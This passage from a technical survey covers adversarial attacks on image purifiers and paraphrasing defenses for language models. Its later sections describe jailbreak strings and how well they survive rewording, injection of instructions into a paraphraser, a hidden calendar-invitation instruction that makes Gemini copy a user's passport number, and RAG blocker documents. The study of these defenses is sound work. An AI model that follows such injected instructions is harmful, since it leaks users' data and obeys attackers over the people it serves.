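With DDPM, a standard attack without access to the random numbers left accuracy at 71.9% on CIFAR-10. When Liu and Wei used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%. On ImageNet, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They conclude that the robustness that remains when the random numbers are fixed comes from compression, and that the rest, 48 of the 72 points on CIFAR-10, comes from the attacker's difficulty in finding the right direction.

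An attacker normally calculates which small change to the image most increases the classifier's error, but that change depends on the random numbers the purifier uses. Liu and Wei compared attacks calculated for two different sets of random numbers and found a correlation of only 0.08, so an attack prepared for one set is poorly suited to another. Attackers usually respond by averaging the calculation over many sets, but the correlation between the averaged attack and the best attack for the set in use was still only 0.17, because averaging targets the purifier's typical behavior rather than its behavior with that set. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to 59.3%, compared with 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers.

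Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion with a different method in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They gave the attacker the random numbers for the forward process, the reverse process or both. DDIM, which uses random numbers only in the forward process, lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew them. DDPM kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the random numbers for the reverse process. If the forward noise were the main defense, both versions should have failed once the attacker knew it. According to Liu and Wei, who cite this result alongside their own, robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew all the random numbers.

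There were earlier signs of this. In 2018, Samangouei and colleagues listed an attacker who knows the random starting points as a separate threat. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they switched to a reverse process without fresh noise, and they suggested that the loss of randomness was the reason.

Attackers rarely know the random numbers, though they might if, for instance, the service generates them from a predictable seed. The numbers normally act as a secret key, so the results with unknown numbers are more relevant to the security of a deployed system. But this protection has weaknesses that compression doesn't have. Liu and Wei's account implies that a better-aimed attack would lower the measured robustness further, so part of the protection may only reflect how much computation attackers have used so far. An attacker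 can also resubmit the same image until a draw of random numbers lets it through.

These results contradict the claim that purification turns an attacked image into an ordinary one. After purification with fixed random numbers, the classifier is right on 86% of ordinary images but only 24% of attacked ones, a gap too large for the two groups to come from the same distribution. Purification leaves a weakened trace of the attack in a picture that looks normal, and it makes that trace hard for the attacker to control. Both effects are useful, and without a defense the same attacks succeed nearly every time. But purification only partly reduces the attack to a known threat, and most of the measured protection comes from the attacker not knowing the random numbers.

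### Changing the purifier

Some newer designs train the diffusion model on attacks so that it removes more of them. A standard diffusion model is trained only on clean images with Gaussian noise added. Li and colleagues' ADBM instead learns a path, or "bridge", from the noisy attacked image to the clean original. During training, the method generates an attack against the purifier and classifier together, adds it to the image, and trains the diffusion model to remove both the attack and the noise. The classifier stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 47.7% against the kind of attack used in training, and from 49.1% to 53.5% on average across that kind and two others not used in training.

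Purification loses some of its appeal with this improvement, because the defender now has to choose attacks to train on. The gains on the two unseen kinds of attack suggest that the model learned something more general, although all three kinds make small changes to color values. The method also starts from an existing diffusion model and takes about a tenth as many training steps as building one from scratch.

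Liu and colleagues also train on attacks, but they first give them the statistics of Gaussian noise, which diffusion models are trained to remove. Their method ranks the values in an attack from smallest to largest, replaces them with Gaussian random numbers in the same order, and mixes in ordinary noise. The result keeps some of the attack's structure. In their tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 56% to 62%. Accuracy also improved when the attacker knew all the random numbers, so the gain doesn't come only from randomness making attacks harder to aim. On ImageNet, accuracy under the strongest attack rose only from 35.3% to 35.8%.

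Other designs change the noise. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, combined a better diffusion model with a more efficient reverse process and tighter control over its randomness. Nguyen and colleagues' NADD uses far more forward noise than DiffPure and adds more during the reverse process. That much noise would normally erase the subject of the picture, so NADD pulls the image back toward the input as it removes the noise. An earlier method that did this tended to restore the attack along with the picture. NADD therefore pulls the image toward a random point within a set range of distances from the input, and stops pulling before the final steps.

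With this design, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet against changes of up to 4 brightness steps, about two percentage points above the previous best. NADD takes 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for the previous best method, which purifies each image eight times. The theory behind NADD supports the outer edge of the ring better than the inner one. With 38 steps, the proof guarantees only about a 0.5% chance that the image stays outside a tiny inner radius, so the evidence that NADD avoids restoring the attack comes from experiments.

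It is also unclear how much of NADD's robustness comes from removing attacks. The pull toward the input keeps some of the attacker's change, which works against compression, while the extra noise makes attacks harder to aim. Nguyen and colleagues themselves conjecture that more noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. Liu and Wei instead recommend a purifier that compresses strongly while keeping ordinary images recognizable, which would not need randomness to be robust. They have not yet tested their explanation on purifiers that work on a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, or on purifiers that use flow matching, a newer alternative to diffusion.

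## How attackers defeat image purification, and the replies

A purifier is a model, so an attacker who has copies of the purifier and the classifier can attack the two together, end to end. MagNet collapsed in 2017 once the attacker knew its autoencoder, which showed how much such knowledge matters.

The usual search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). A *gradient* lists, for each color value, how much the model's error would change if that value increased slightly. PGD moves every color value a little in the direction that increases the error, undoes any movement beyond the permitted limit, and repeats. Most tests of purifiers on CIFAR-10 set the limit at 8/255 in the *ℓ∞ norm*, so no color value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

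PGD needs a gradient for the whole system, and many purifiers don't provide a useful one. For a few years, this made them look much safer than they were.

### Approximating the map and averaging over its randomness

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three ways defenses make the gradient less useful to attackers, and found a way around each.

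Some maps have no gradient to follow. Suppose a map rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Most tiny changes to the image then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But because the rounded image is still close to the original, the attacker can run the real map forward and, only when calculating the gradient, treat the map as if it returned its input unchanged. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. For a map that alters the image more, the attacker can calculate the gradient using any smooth function that approximates the map. This technique is called *backward pass differentiable approximation*. It works only if the real map stays in the forward calculation. When Athalye and his coauthors used the approximation in both directions against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely.

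Random maps are the second obstacle, because the gradient changes with every draw of random numbers. The remedy is to average over many draws, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(T(x))] = E[∇f(T(x))]

The attacker draws random numbers from the same distribution as the defender, calculates a gradient for each draw, and follows the average.

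The third obstacle for attackers is a long calculation. Defense-GAN searches in many small steps for the generated image closest to the input, and a gradient traced back through those steps tends to vanish or explode. An attacker can avoid the search by considering only images the generator can produce. An ideal purifier returns those unchanged, so if one of them resembles the original and fools the classifier, purification won't help.

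Athalye and his coauthors tested nine defenses without certificates, all accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Seven depended on spoiled gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Under attacks limited to 8/255, PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for a classifier trained on attacks. Defense-GAN, the one partially defeated, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, partly because imperfections in its generator disrupted the attack. With a generator that worked as intended, accuracy would have been 0%.

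The same paper listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. For example, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the five signs don't cover every case, so their absence isn't proof. The 2022 paper focused mainly on defenses that add random noise, which diffusion purifiers do in large amounts.

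### DiffPure under better attacks

DiffPure combined the practical difficulties of all three obstacles, since it runs a large network many times with fresh noise. Computing an exact gradient the ordinary way requires storing every intermediate result, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the *adjoint method*, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. Their attack left DiffPure with about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

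The older attack, which computes gradients as if the map did nothing, left the defense with even more accuracy, about 81%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that these gradients are misleading because a diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean image, whereas blurring or JPEG compression leaves it nearly unchanged.

The weak point of the 2022 evaluation was the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but in practice depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles the equations. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead calculated gradients on a shortened copy of the purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps and so fits in memory. They then tested the resulting image on the full purifier. With PGD and averaging in both cases, accuracy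 was 74% with adjoint gradients and 47% with gradients from the short copy.

The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that researchers treat as the standard test for classifiers, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 64% using the same short copy. PGD with averaging reduced it 17 points further.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) saves memory in another way. It stores only the intermediate images, then recalculates the purifier one segment at a time while tracing the gradient back. It also adds a second objective that pushes the images in the reverse process away from their counterparts in the forward process. This provides a signal in the middle of the long calculation, where the signal from the classifier may have faded. Li and colleagues used a simpler attack with exact gradients, 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws at each step. Doubling the number of steps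 or draws made no difference.

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The two classifiers are a smaller and a larger version of the same network.

| Source | Attack | What counts as success | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One try | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with averaging, short copy | One try | 46.84% | 51.13% |
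| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | One try | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with averaging, exact gradients | One try | – | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Any of ten copies | – | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The same | Majority of ten copies | – | 39.45% |

Papers quote different numbers for what seems to be the same result, mostly because there are two classifiers. Lee and Kim's figure is 46.84% in some papers and 51.13% in others. But *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists DiffPure at 51.25% with the smaller classifier. Li and colleagues report 45.83% for the full 100-step DDPM process and 42.16% for five steps of DDIM. Sampling error accounts for some of the remaining variation. A test on 512 images has a margin of error of about four points, so the differences between 45.31%, 45.83% and 46.88% could be due to chance.

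### Trying again

The single-try figures apply only if the attacker submits each image once. If an image has a 5% chance of getting through each time the purifier draws new random numbers, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

How much retrying helps an attacker depends on how the defense's failures are spread across images. A single-try accuracy of 50% could mean that every attacked image fools the system half the time, in which case ten tries will defeat it on almost all of them. It could also mean that half the images always fool the system and the rest never do, in which case retrying gains nothing.

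The 2024 attack DiffHammer came with a test that counts the attacker as successful if any of ten purified copies of an image fools the classifier. The limit of ten is meant to represent a service, such as a login page, that blocks a user after several failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that senders of spam or phishing messages face no such limit.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues adopted the ten-copy test and found errors in how earlier attacks had calculated gradients. In some code, for instance, a rounding error could make the backward calculation evaluate the purifier at slightly different time steps from the forward one. Other attacks averaged over too few random draws because standard tools processed the draws one at a time. Under the ten-copy test, DiffHammer's code for a plain gradient attack had left DiffPure with 37% accuracy. With corrected gradients, accuracy fell to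 17%.

Better gradients account for only part of the drop from 46% to 17%, and most of it seems to come from counting repeated tries. When Kassis and colleagues allowed a single try, corrected gradients left DiffPure with 48% after ten attack steps, no lower than the 46% that Li and colleagues had reached with 200 steps.

An attacker with exactly ten submissions would probably do somewhat worse than the 17% suggests. The test checks ten copies at every step of the attack and stops as soon as one fools the classifier, so an image can get up to 1,000 draws over 100 steps. The attacker would then need another lucky draw when submitting the finished image. In a test that purified the finished image 20 times and no earlier versions, the smaller classifier kept 31% accuracy, although that attack ran for only 20 steps.

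### Steering the purifier

Kassis and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation for why purification should work. According to that explanation, the chance that a purifier produces a particular image depends on how natural the image is and how close it is to the input. The purifier should therefore almost never produce an unnatural image, whatever the attacker puts in.

This holds for an ideal purifier, but a real one uses a neural network to estimate, at each step, which direction would make the image more natural. An attacker can choose inputs on which those estimates are wrong. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack using the gradient of the whole system optimizes the entire sequence of intermediate images. The purifier's parameters stay fixed, but the attacker's input changes the network's estimates at every step, steering the sequence toward an image the classifier mislabels.

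The theorem identifies what the attack acts on but not how far accuracy will fall, so the case depends on the experiments. One experiment supports it well by comparing the plain attack with DiffAttack and DiffHammer, which add special techniques for getting around a purifier. Those techniques shouldn't be necessary if the ordinary gradient already steers the purifier. With corrected gradients and a majority vote over ten copies, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.5% under the plain attack, 39.5% under DiffAttack and 38.3% under DiffHammer, where the difference amounts to three images out of 256.

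The residual gap is also too large for the usual account to explain, as it was in Liu and Wei's tests. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times. The classifier was right on all ten copies for 89% of ordinary images and 17% of attacked images, a gap of 72 percentage points.

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, generates a new picture from noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported about 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't calculate by default. Kassis and colleagues calculated it, and accuracy fell to between 3% and 4% when one misclassified copy out of 128 counted as a failure. With a majority vote over the copies, accuracy was at most 28%, still lower than DiffPure's.

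All these attacks change each color value separately, which tends to produce fine speckle that the purifier's noise can partly cover. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighboring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The result fits the compression account, in which purifiers remove speckle more easily than the kinds of variation found in natural images.

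This 3% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table because the attack has no ℓ∞ limit, so individual color values may change by more than 8 steps. Kassis and colleagues instead limited the attack with LPIPS, a neural network's score of visual difference, and took the threshold from earlier work on image watermarks. An alteration that people don't notice is still a threat to a defender, however researchers measure it.

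### Voting over several copies

The simplest reply to repeated tries is to purify each input several times and take a majority vote. As with SmoothLLM's altered prompts, voting stops an attack that works on a minority of copies but helps one that works on most of them.

Voting raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 17% to 39%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and eight copies, it went from 12% to 30% for one classifier. Lee and Kim had concluded earlier that combining several purification runs improves accuracy on clean images but leaves robust accuracy about the same. The two findings are consistent because they use different baselines. Lee and Kim compared voting with a single try, and 39% is no better than the 46% to 51% in single-try tests. Voting removes the advantage an attacker gets from retrying, but it requires running the purifier ten times and doesn't improve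 the purifier itself.

Purifying the same image repeatedly gave a modest improvement. Lee and Kim's own design purifies each image eight times in sequence, starting with small amounts of noise, and then combines ten such runs. It kept 56% to 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 47% to 51% for DiffPure under the same kind of attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues object in *Keep It Real* (2025) that Lee and Kim tested this design only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, not with one developed for the new design.

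Adding a purifier to an already robust classifier can even make it worse. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier that kept 69% accuracy on its own. With the purifier, it kept 58%, and doubling the number of noise steps lowered that to 53%. Nie and colleagues found in 2022 that the combination helped, but they relied on adjoint gradients.

### Purifiers that optimize

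Some newer purifiers don't run the diffusion process at all. They adjust the image step by step to improve a score based on a diffusion model. Wesego and Rooshenas presented one of these, called TARO, in May 2026. At each step, it adds two different amounts of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The version with more noise loses most of the attack but also some detail, while the one with less noise keeps the detail and more of the attack. TARO then moves the image toward a target that combines them:

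target = coarse + γ(fine − coarse)

Here "coarse" is the denoised version that had more noise, and "fine" is the one that had less. Setting γ to 1 would give only the fine version. Wesego and Rooshenas set γ to 1.4 in most of their CIFAR-10 tests, which exaggerates the difference between them.

With the smaller classifier and a limit of 8/255, TARO kept 88% accuracy under PGD with averaging, close to its 93% on clean images. But the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient instead of computing it through all of TARO's steps. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with the full gradient, accuracy fell to 71%.

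Even 71% may be too high. The test covered only 128 images, so the margin of error is about eight points. AutoAttack was also much weaker than PGD against DiffPure. The 71% figure is almost exactly the accuracy that DiffPure's designers reported in 2022, before other groups attacked the defense.

A version of TARO that also uses a model of what attacks look like did better. It kept 87.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with the full gradient, and 90% under DiffBreak's smooth changes, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0%. The DiffBreak test used only 64 images per trial, and Wesego and Rooshenas give no DiffBreak result for plain TARO. Like ADBM, this version has to learn from examples of attacks.

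Wesego and Rooshenas give a good reason for caution. They re-examined CLIPure, another purifier that optimizes the image. Its designers had reported robust accuracy of 91% and 88% for two versions. The earlier attack had treated each adjustment CLIPure makes to the image as a constant, so it couldn't calculate how changing the input would alter those adjustments. When they restored the missing part of the gradient, both versions fell to 0%. TARO's own calculation also holds some quantities constant, but removing that feature lowered its accuracy under PGD by only one or two points. This rules out one simple mistake, but it doesn't replace an attack by someone trying to break TARO.

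### Compression with realistic detail

Lossy compression is an older kind of purifier. It discards details that people don't notice, and these may include the attacker's changes. JPEG gives little protection, because attackers can replace its rounding with a smooth approximation. In tests by Räber and colleagues, a standard ImageNet classifier defended by JPEG had 5% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

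Newer compressors are neural networks, which designers can train to fill in plausible detail where the original is missing. For example, if the compressed file doesn't record the exact texture of a tree's leaves, the network generates one. Räber and colleagues compared compressors with low and high *realism*, meaning how closely their outputs resemble natural images as a group. They tried several adaptive attacks, including one that trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under the most effective attack on each compressor.

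| Compressor | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperprior and its realistic version, HiFiC | 1% | 12% | 0% | 7% |
| CRDR | 16% | 35% | 9% | 21% |
| MRIC | 27% | 39% | 12% | 21% |

Realism helped every compressor at both limits. This fits the reduction, since a realistic output is closer to the classifier's training images. The invented detail may also hide what remains of the attack. Räber and colleagues conclude that spoiled gradients don't explain the difference, and they present realism as an obstacle that future attacks will have to overcome.

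The protection is still weak. Even with the best compressors, the classifier gets nearly four in five images wrong at 8/255 and more than nine in ten at 16/255. The attacks mostly ran for only ten steps, and the group tried only PGD against MRIC, so stronger attacks may lower accuracy further. One advantage of these compressors over diffusion purifiers is that they use no randomness, so resubmitting an image gives the same answer. But this also lets an attacker with a copy of the system check in advance that an image will work.

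### Keeping the purifier secret

An attacker needs a copy of the purifier to calculate gradients through it, so a defender might try to keep it secret. Earlier tests suggested that this would help. Li and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 94% without an attack to between 91% and 93% at 8/255, against attackers who could only query the system or who prepared their images on the undefended classifier.

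Those attackers did not account for the possible presence of a purifier. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested attackers who assume a purifier is present but don't know which one. The researchers prepared attacks with PGD and averaging on a public stand-in, a diffusion purifier shortened to three denoising steps. They then ran the attack images through eight other purifiers, ranging from blurring and JPEG to DiffPure and several newer diffusion methods. The attacker never queried any of the eight. The test used 500 ImageNet-style pictures that every system had classified correctly, and a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

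The attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time on average against the eight purifiers, or 80.4% when the average includes the classifier with no purifier. Success rates ranged from 58% to 96%. Against DiffPure the rate was 64%, compared with 6% for images prepared on the classifier alone. Each image took about 2.3 minutes to prepare.

The choice of stand-in made a large difference. Attacks prepared on a blurring filter succeeded nearly every time against blurring, but only 7% to 8% of the time against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack prepared on a weak purifier may depend on changes that a stronger one would remove. An attack that survives a strong purifier uses changes that most others also let through. To check this, they added random changes to images and recorded which parts of each purifier's output still varied. These parts overlapped for every pair of purifiers.

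A defender therefore gains little by hiding which purifier it uses if a strong one of the same general kind is public. Switching at random among several purifiers probably wouldn't help much either, since one image can defeat most of them. MagNet chose among autoencoders at random on the assumption that an attack on one would fail on the others.

The experiment does not show how much keeping the classifier secret would help. The attacker had the exact classifier behind all eight purifiers, and attacks on ordinary classifiers transfer poorly to other classifiers at this limit. Images that Wang and colleagues prepared with PGD on the same undefended classifier fooled three classifiers of other designs only 3% of the time on average. Hiding the classifier might therefore protect a system more than hiding the purifier, but many services build on public classifiers that an attacker can download.

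## Paraphrasing text before the model reads it

In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed paraphrasing as the text counterpart of image purification. A second language model, the paraphraser, restates the user's prompt to clean it, much as a diffusion model redraws an image to clean it. The protected model receives only the restated version.

Paraphrasing works best against jailbreaks that attach a string of odd tokens, found by automatic search, to a harmful request. The string works only if it reaches the protected model almost unchanged, and the paraphraser usually leaves it out because it means nothing. The protected model then receives the harmful request in plain prose, which its developers trained it to refuse. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a prompt asked for a plan to break into a computer network. The protected model answered the original prompt but refused ChatGPT's paraphrase,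 which omitted the string.

### Three models behind the same paraphraser

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts for three small open models, Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca. The search for attack strings had used only the first two. The table shows how many harmful requests succeeded.

| Model | Attack string | Attack string, paraphrased | No attack string | Residual gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
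| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% | 2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% | −7 |

The known threat here is a harmful request in plain prose, so the success rate without an attack string is the known-threat failure rate.

Paraphrasing worked on all three models, because each one then did about as well against the attack as it does against plain harmful requests. The attack still succeeded 88% of the time on Alpaca, but Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack string, so there were almost no refusals for the paraphraser to restore. The system's safety then depended on how well the protected model refused plain requests. Vicuna refused nearly all of them, Guanaco about two thirds and Alpaca hardly any. Removing the attack string more reliably would have cut Guanaco's 33% attack success rate by only two percentage points. To remove the other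 31, Guanaco's developers would have to train it to refuse better.

Alpaca's gap is negative because ChatGPT sometimes refused to restate a harmful request and returned an apology, which Alpaca then received in place of the request. An attacker therefore has to get past the refusal training of two models, but this extra protection is unreliable. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks that people had shared online, reports that ChatGPT refused in less than 1% of cases when asked to reword them, and that asking again produced a rewrite.

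On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut successful attacks from 74 to 5 and didn't make any failed attack succeed, whereas retokenization had made some plain harmful requests succeed.

### Translating, guessing the request and voting

A defender can also reword a prompt by translating it into another language and back. This keeps the general meaning but changes some of the wording, because translation is imperfect. An attack string has no translation, so it should rarely come back intact.

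In research on jailbreaks, "back-translation" usually means guessing a request from a model's answer. In the version that Yihan Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, the protected model first answers the unmodified prompt. A language model then reads only the answer and guesses what request would have led to it. If the protected model refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original one too. Otherwise the user gets the first answer.

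With this method, the user sees an answer to the original wording, so no detail of an ordinary prompt is lost, and the guessed request only has to preserve the prompt's purpose. The model that guesses the request never receives the attacker's text, although that text can influence the answer the model reads. The method fails if the first answer hides its purpose, and it takes three model runs instead of one.

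Another option is to paraphrase a prompt several times, answer each version and follow the majority, as SmoothLLM does with copies that contain random typing errors. Jiabao Ji and colleagues proposed a defense of this kind, semantic smoothing, in 2024. Each version preserves the meaning in different words, so a jailbreak has to work in most of them. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that voting over altered copies takes too many model runs for real applications. Voting over paraphrases takes even more, since each version requires one run to write and another to answer.

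### Jailbreaks that survive rewording

Many jailbreaks work through their meaning, for example by placing a harmful request inside a story or giving the model a role to play. A faithful paraphrase keeps the story or role, so it also keeps the attack. Making the paraphraser more accurate doesn't solve this, because the attack is part of the meaning it is supposed to preserve.

*Do Anything Now* gives some evidence of how well such jailbreaks keep working from one model version to the next. It collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, such as Discord groups and websites, between December 2022 and December 2023. Prompts from the main communities succeeded 69% of the time on average against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but only 10% of the time against the November version. The November version refused to do even a simple sum when it came with one of these prompts, so the researchers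 suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against known jailbreaks.

Rewording the prompts got many of them past the safeguard. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10% to 34%, and rewriting them with a language model raised it to 36–38%. The success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 48% to 60% after translation, to about 70% after rewriting by a language model, and to 86% after random typing errors were added to 10% of its words.

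These tests don't measure paraphrasing as a defense, because the attacker did the rewording. An attacker can try several rewrites and keep one that works, which usually took fewer than ten tries, while a defender's paraphraser rewrites each prompt only once. Still, the tests show that a jailbreak can keep working in new words. They also suggest that a paraphraser could help an attacker by disguising a known jailbreak from a safeguard that recognizes its wording. A service that uses both should therefore check the original prompt before paraphrasing it.

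Rewording can also weaken a readable jailbreak. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and then has a language model examine it. To test it, the researchers replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less like the stored ones. Of the 1,440 reworded prompts, 232 got past the comparison and 20 (1.4% of the total) ended in a successful jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. The researchers suggest that the substitutions removed some of what made the prompts persuasive.

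The two results are compatible because the papers used rewrites for different purposes. *Do Anything Now* measured whether any of several rewrites worked, while *GuardrailAgent* selected rewrites that looked unfamiliar. A defender's paraphraser selects for neither success nor unfamiliarity, so I expect its effect on a readable jailbreak to fall between the two results.

### Attacks on the paraphraser

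An attacker can also try to control what the paraphraser writes. Jain and colleagues first found a string that jailbreaks the protected model, then searched for an input that makes the paraphraser output that string. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser and full access to its parameters, they got it to reproduce all ten tokens of a target string. They expected this to be much harder if the paraphraser's parameters were secret.

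A year later, in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) found an easier way that needs no access to those parameters. To test defenses without arguing over what counts as harmful, they called an answer unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They fine-tuned three models to avoid the word, and all three avoided it on all 285 test questions that invited it. Attack strings from an automatic search then made the models use it at least 96% of the time.

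When ChatGPT did the paraphrasing, those strings almost never worked. Two of the models avoided the word every time, and the third avoided it 99.6% of the time. The researchers then added an instruction telling ChatGPT to leave the string unchanged, which it often did. With that instruction, the models avoided the word only 10%, 38% and 18% of the time.

The same models never used the word when the paraphraser was given a plain question, so the known-threat failure rate was zero and the residual gaps ranged from 62 to 90 percentage points. In the bound p + d + m, the attack raised d, because the paraphraser's output no longer resembled a plain question. The attack is a prompt injection against the paraphraser, because ChatGPT followed an instruction that it should only have restated.

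Kim and colleagues argue that any defense that works only on inputs has this weakness, because it relies on a rule of thumb about what attacks look like. Checking the output for "purple" solves their problem completely. For real harms, an output check is only as good as its definition of harm. A service that checks the whole answer also can't show it to the user as the model writes it.

Later work on rewriting prompts doesn't always test against attackers who know the defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) applies a transformation rule to every prompt but tests it only on attacks prepared without the defense in mind. It doesn't claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule, and it lists this as a central limitation. The Purple Problem results show how much that limitation can matter.

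### Rewriting emails and documents

A defender can try to stop prompt injection by paraphrasing the untrusted data and leaving the user's request unchanged. The paraphrase preserves the general content of the data but should break any string of odd tokens in it.

Once a paraphraser has reduced a jailbreak to a plain harmful request, the model's refusal training can handle it. But an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as updating a calendar event. In plain prose it looks like a legitimate request, so refusal training gives the model no reason to reject it.

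In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much this matters. In their test, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarize a calendar invitation. The invitation contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the event's description. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the right function call with the right number. The attacker doesn't know the number, and the same hidden instruction has to work across 500 conversations that weren't used to prepare it.

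The researchers used three automated attacks. Beam Search adds odd tokens to an instruction, while Actor Critic and TAP write readable instructions and improve them by trial and error. The table shows success rates with and without a second model paraphrasing the invitation.

| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, attack prepared without it | Paraphrasing, attack prepared against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
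| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing stopped most of the attacks with odd tokens, as it had on Vicuna. It was much less effective against readable instructions, and TAP regained almost all its effectiveness once it was optimized against the defense. That optimization took 1,080 queries to Gemini, fewer than the 4,320 used for the best TAP attack on the undefended model.

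Beam Search and Actor Critic did worse when adapted to the defense. Shi and colleagues compare this to image defenses that spoil gradients. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the relevant figure for a defender is 95.2%. Gemini would not normally copy a passport number after reading an ordinary invitation, so nearly all of that 95.2% is residual gap.

As with SmoothLLM, voting over several paraphrases would probably help against an attack that usually fails, such as Beam Search, but would make TAP succeed even more often.

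Paraphrasing looked more effective in earlier tests, where the attacks were not adapted to it. In a similar email attack on two versions of Gemini 1.5, it reduced the success rates of Beam Search and Actor Critic to 1% or less. TAP still succeeded 40% of the time on one version and 36% on the other.

Checking Gemini's actions worked better than rewriting its inputs. Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that was given the user's request and Gemini's response, but not the untrusted data, and judged whether the response made sense. The best attack prepared against it succeeded 3% of the time. The classifier would probably miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's, such as forwarding emails to the wrong address when the user has asked Gemini to forward some.

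### Rewriting questions and search results

Many services search a collection of documents for material relevant to a user's question and give the model both the material and the question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that an attacker can stop such a service from answering a particular question by adding one "blocker" document to the collection. The document begins with a copy of the expected question, so that the service retrieves it, and continues with tokens found by an automatic search. The model then replies that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe.

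Paraphrased blockers worked less than 10% of the time in every case Shafran and colleagues tested. But a service would have to paraphrase every document in its collection, because it doesn't know which ones are hostile. The researchers call this unrealistic because it would be expensive and would probably make the answers worse.

Paraphrasing the question takes much less computation than paraphrasing the documents, and it leaves the documents unchanged. The search usually still found the blocker document, but the document rarely caused a refusal. For one type of refusal, its success rate fell from 66% to 10% on Llama 2 and from 39% to 4% on Vicuna.

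This protection relies on the attacker preparing for only one wording of the question. Shafran and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could prepare for several, but they did not test this. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested it with a different attack, which plants instructions in documents. Paraphrasing the question typically reduced the attack's success by less than 10%. When the attacker prepared the text for several phrasings at once, the attack worked as well as before or better.

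Rewriting the question only makes the attacker's text a worse match for it. That text still reaches the model unchanged, so this isn't really a reduction to a known threat.

### Removing instructions instead of rewording them

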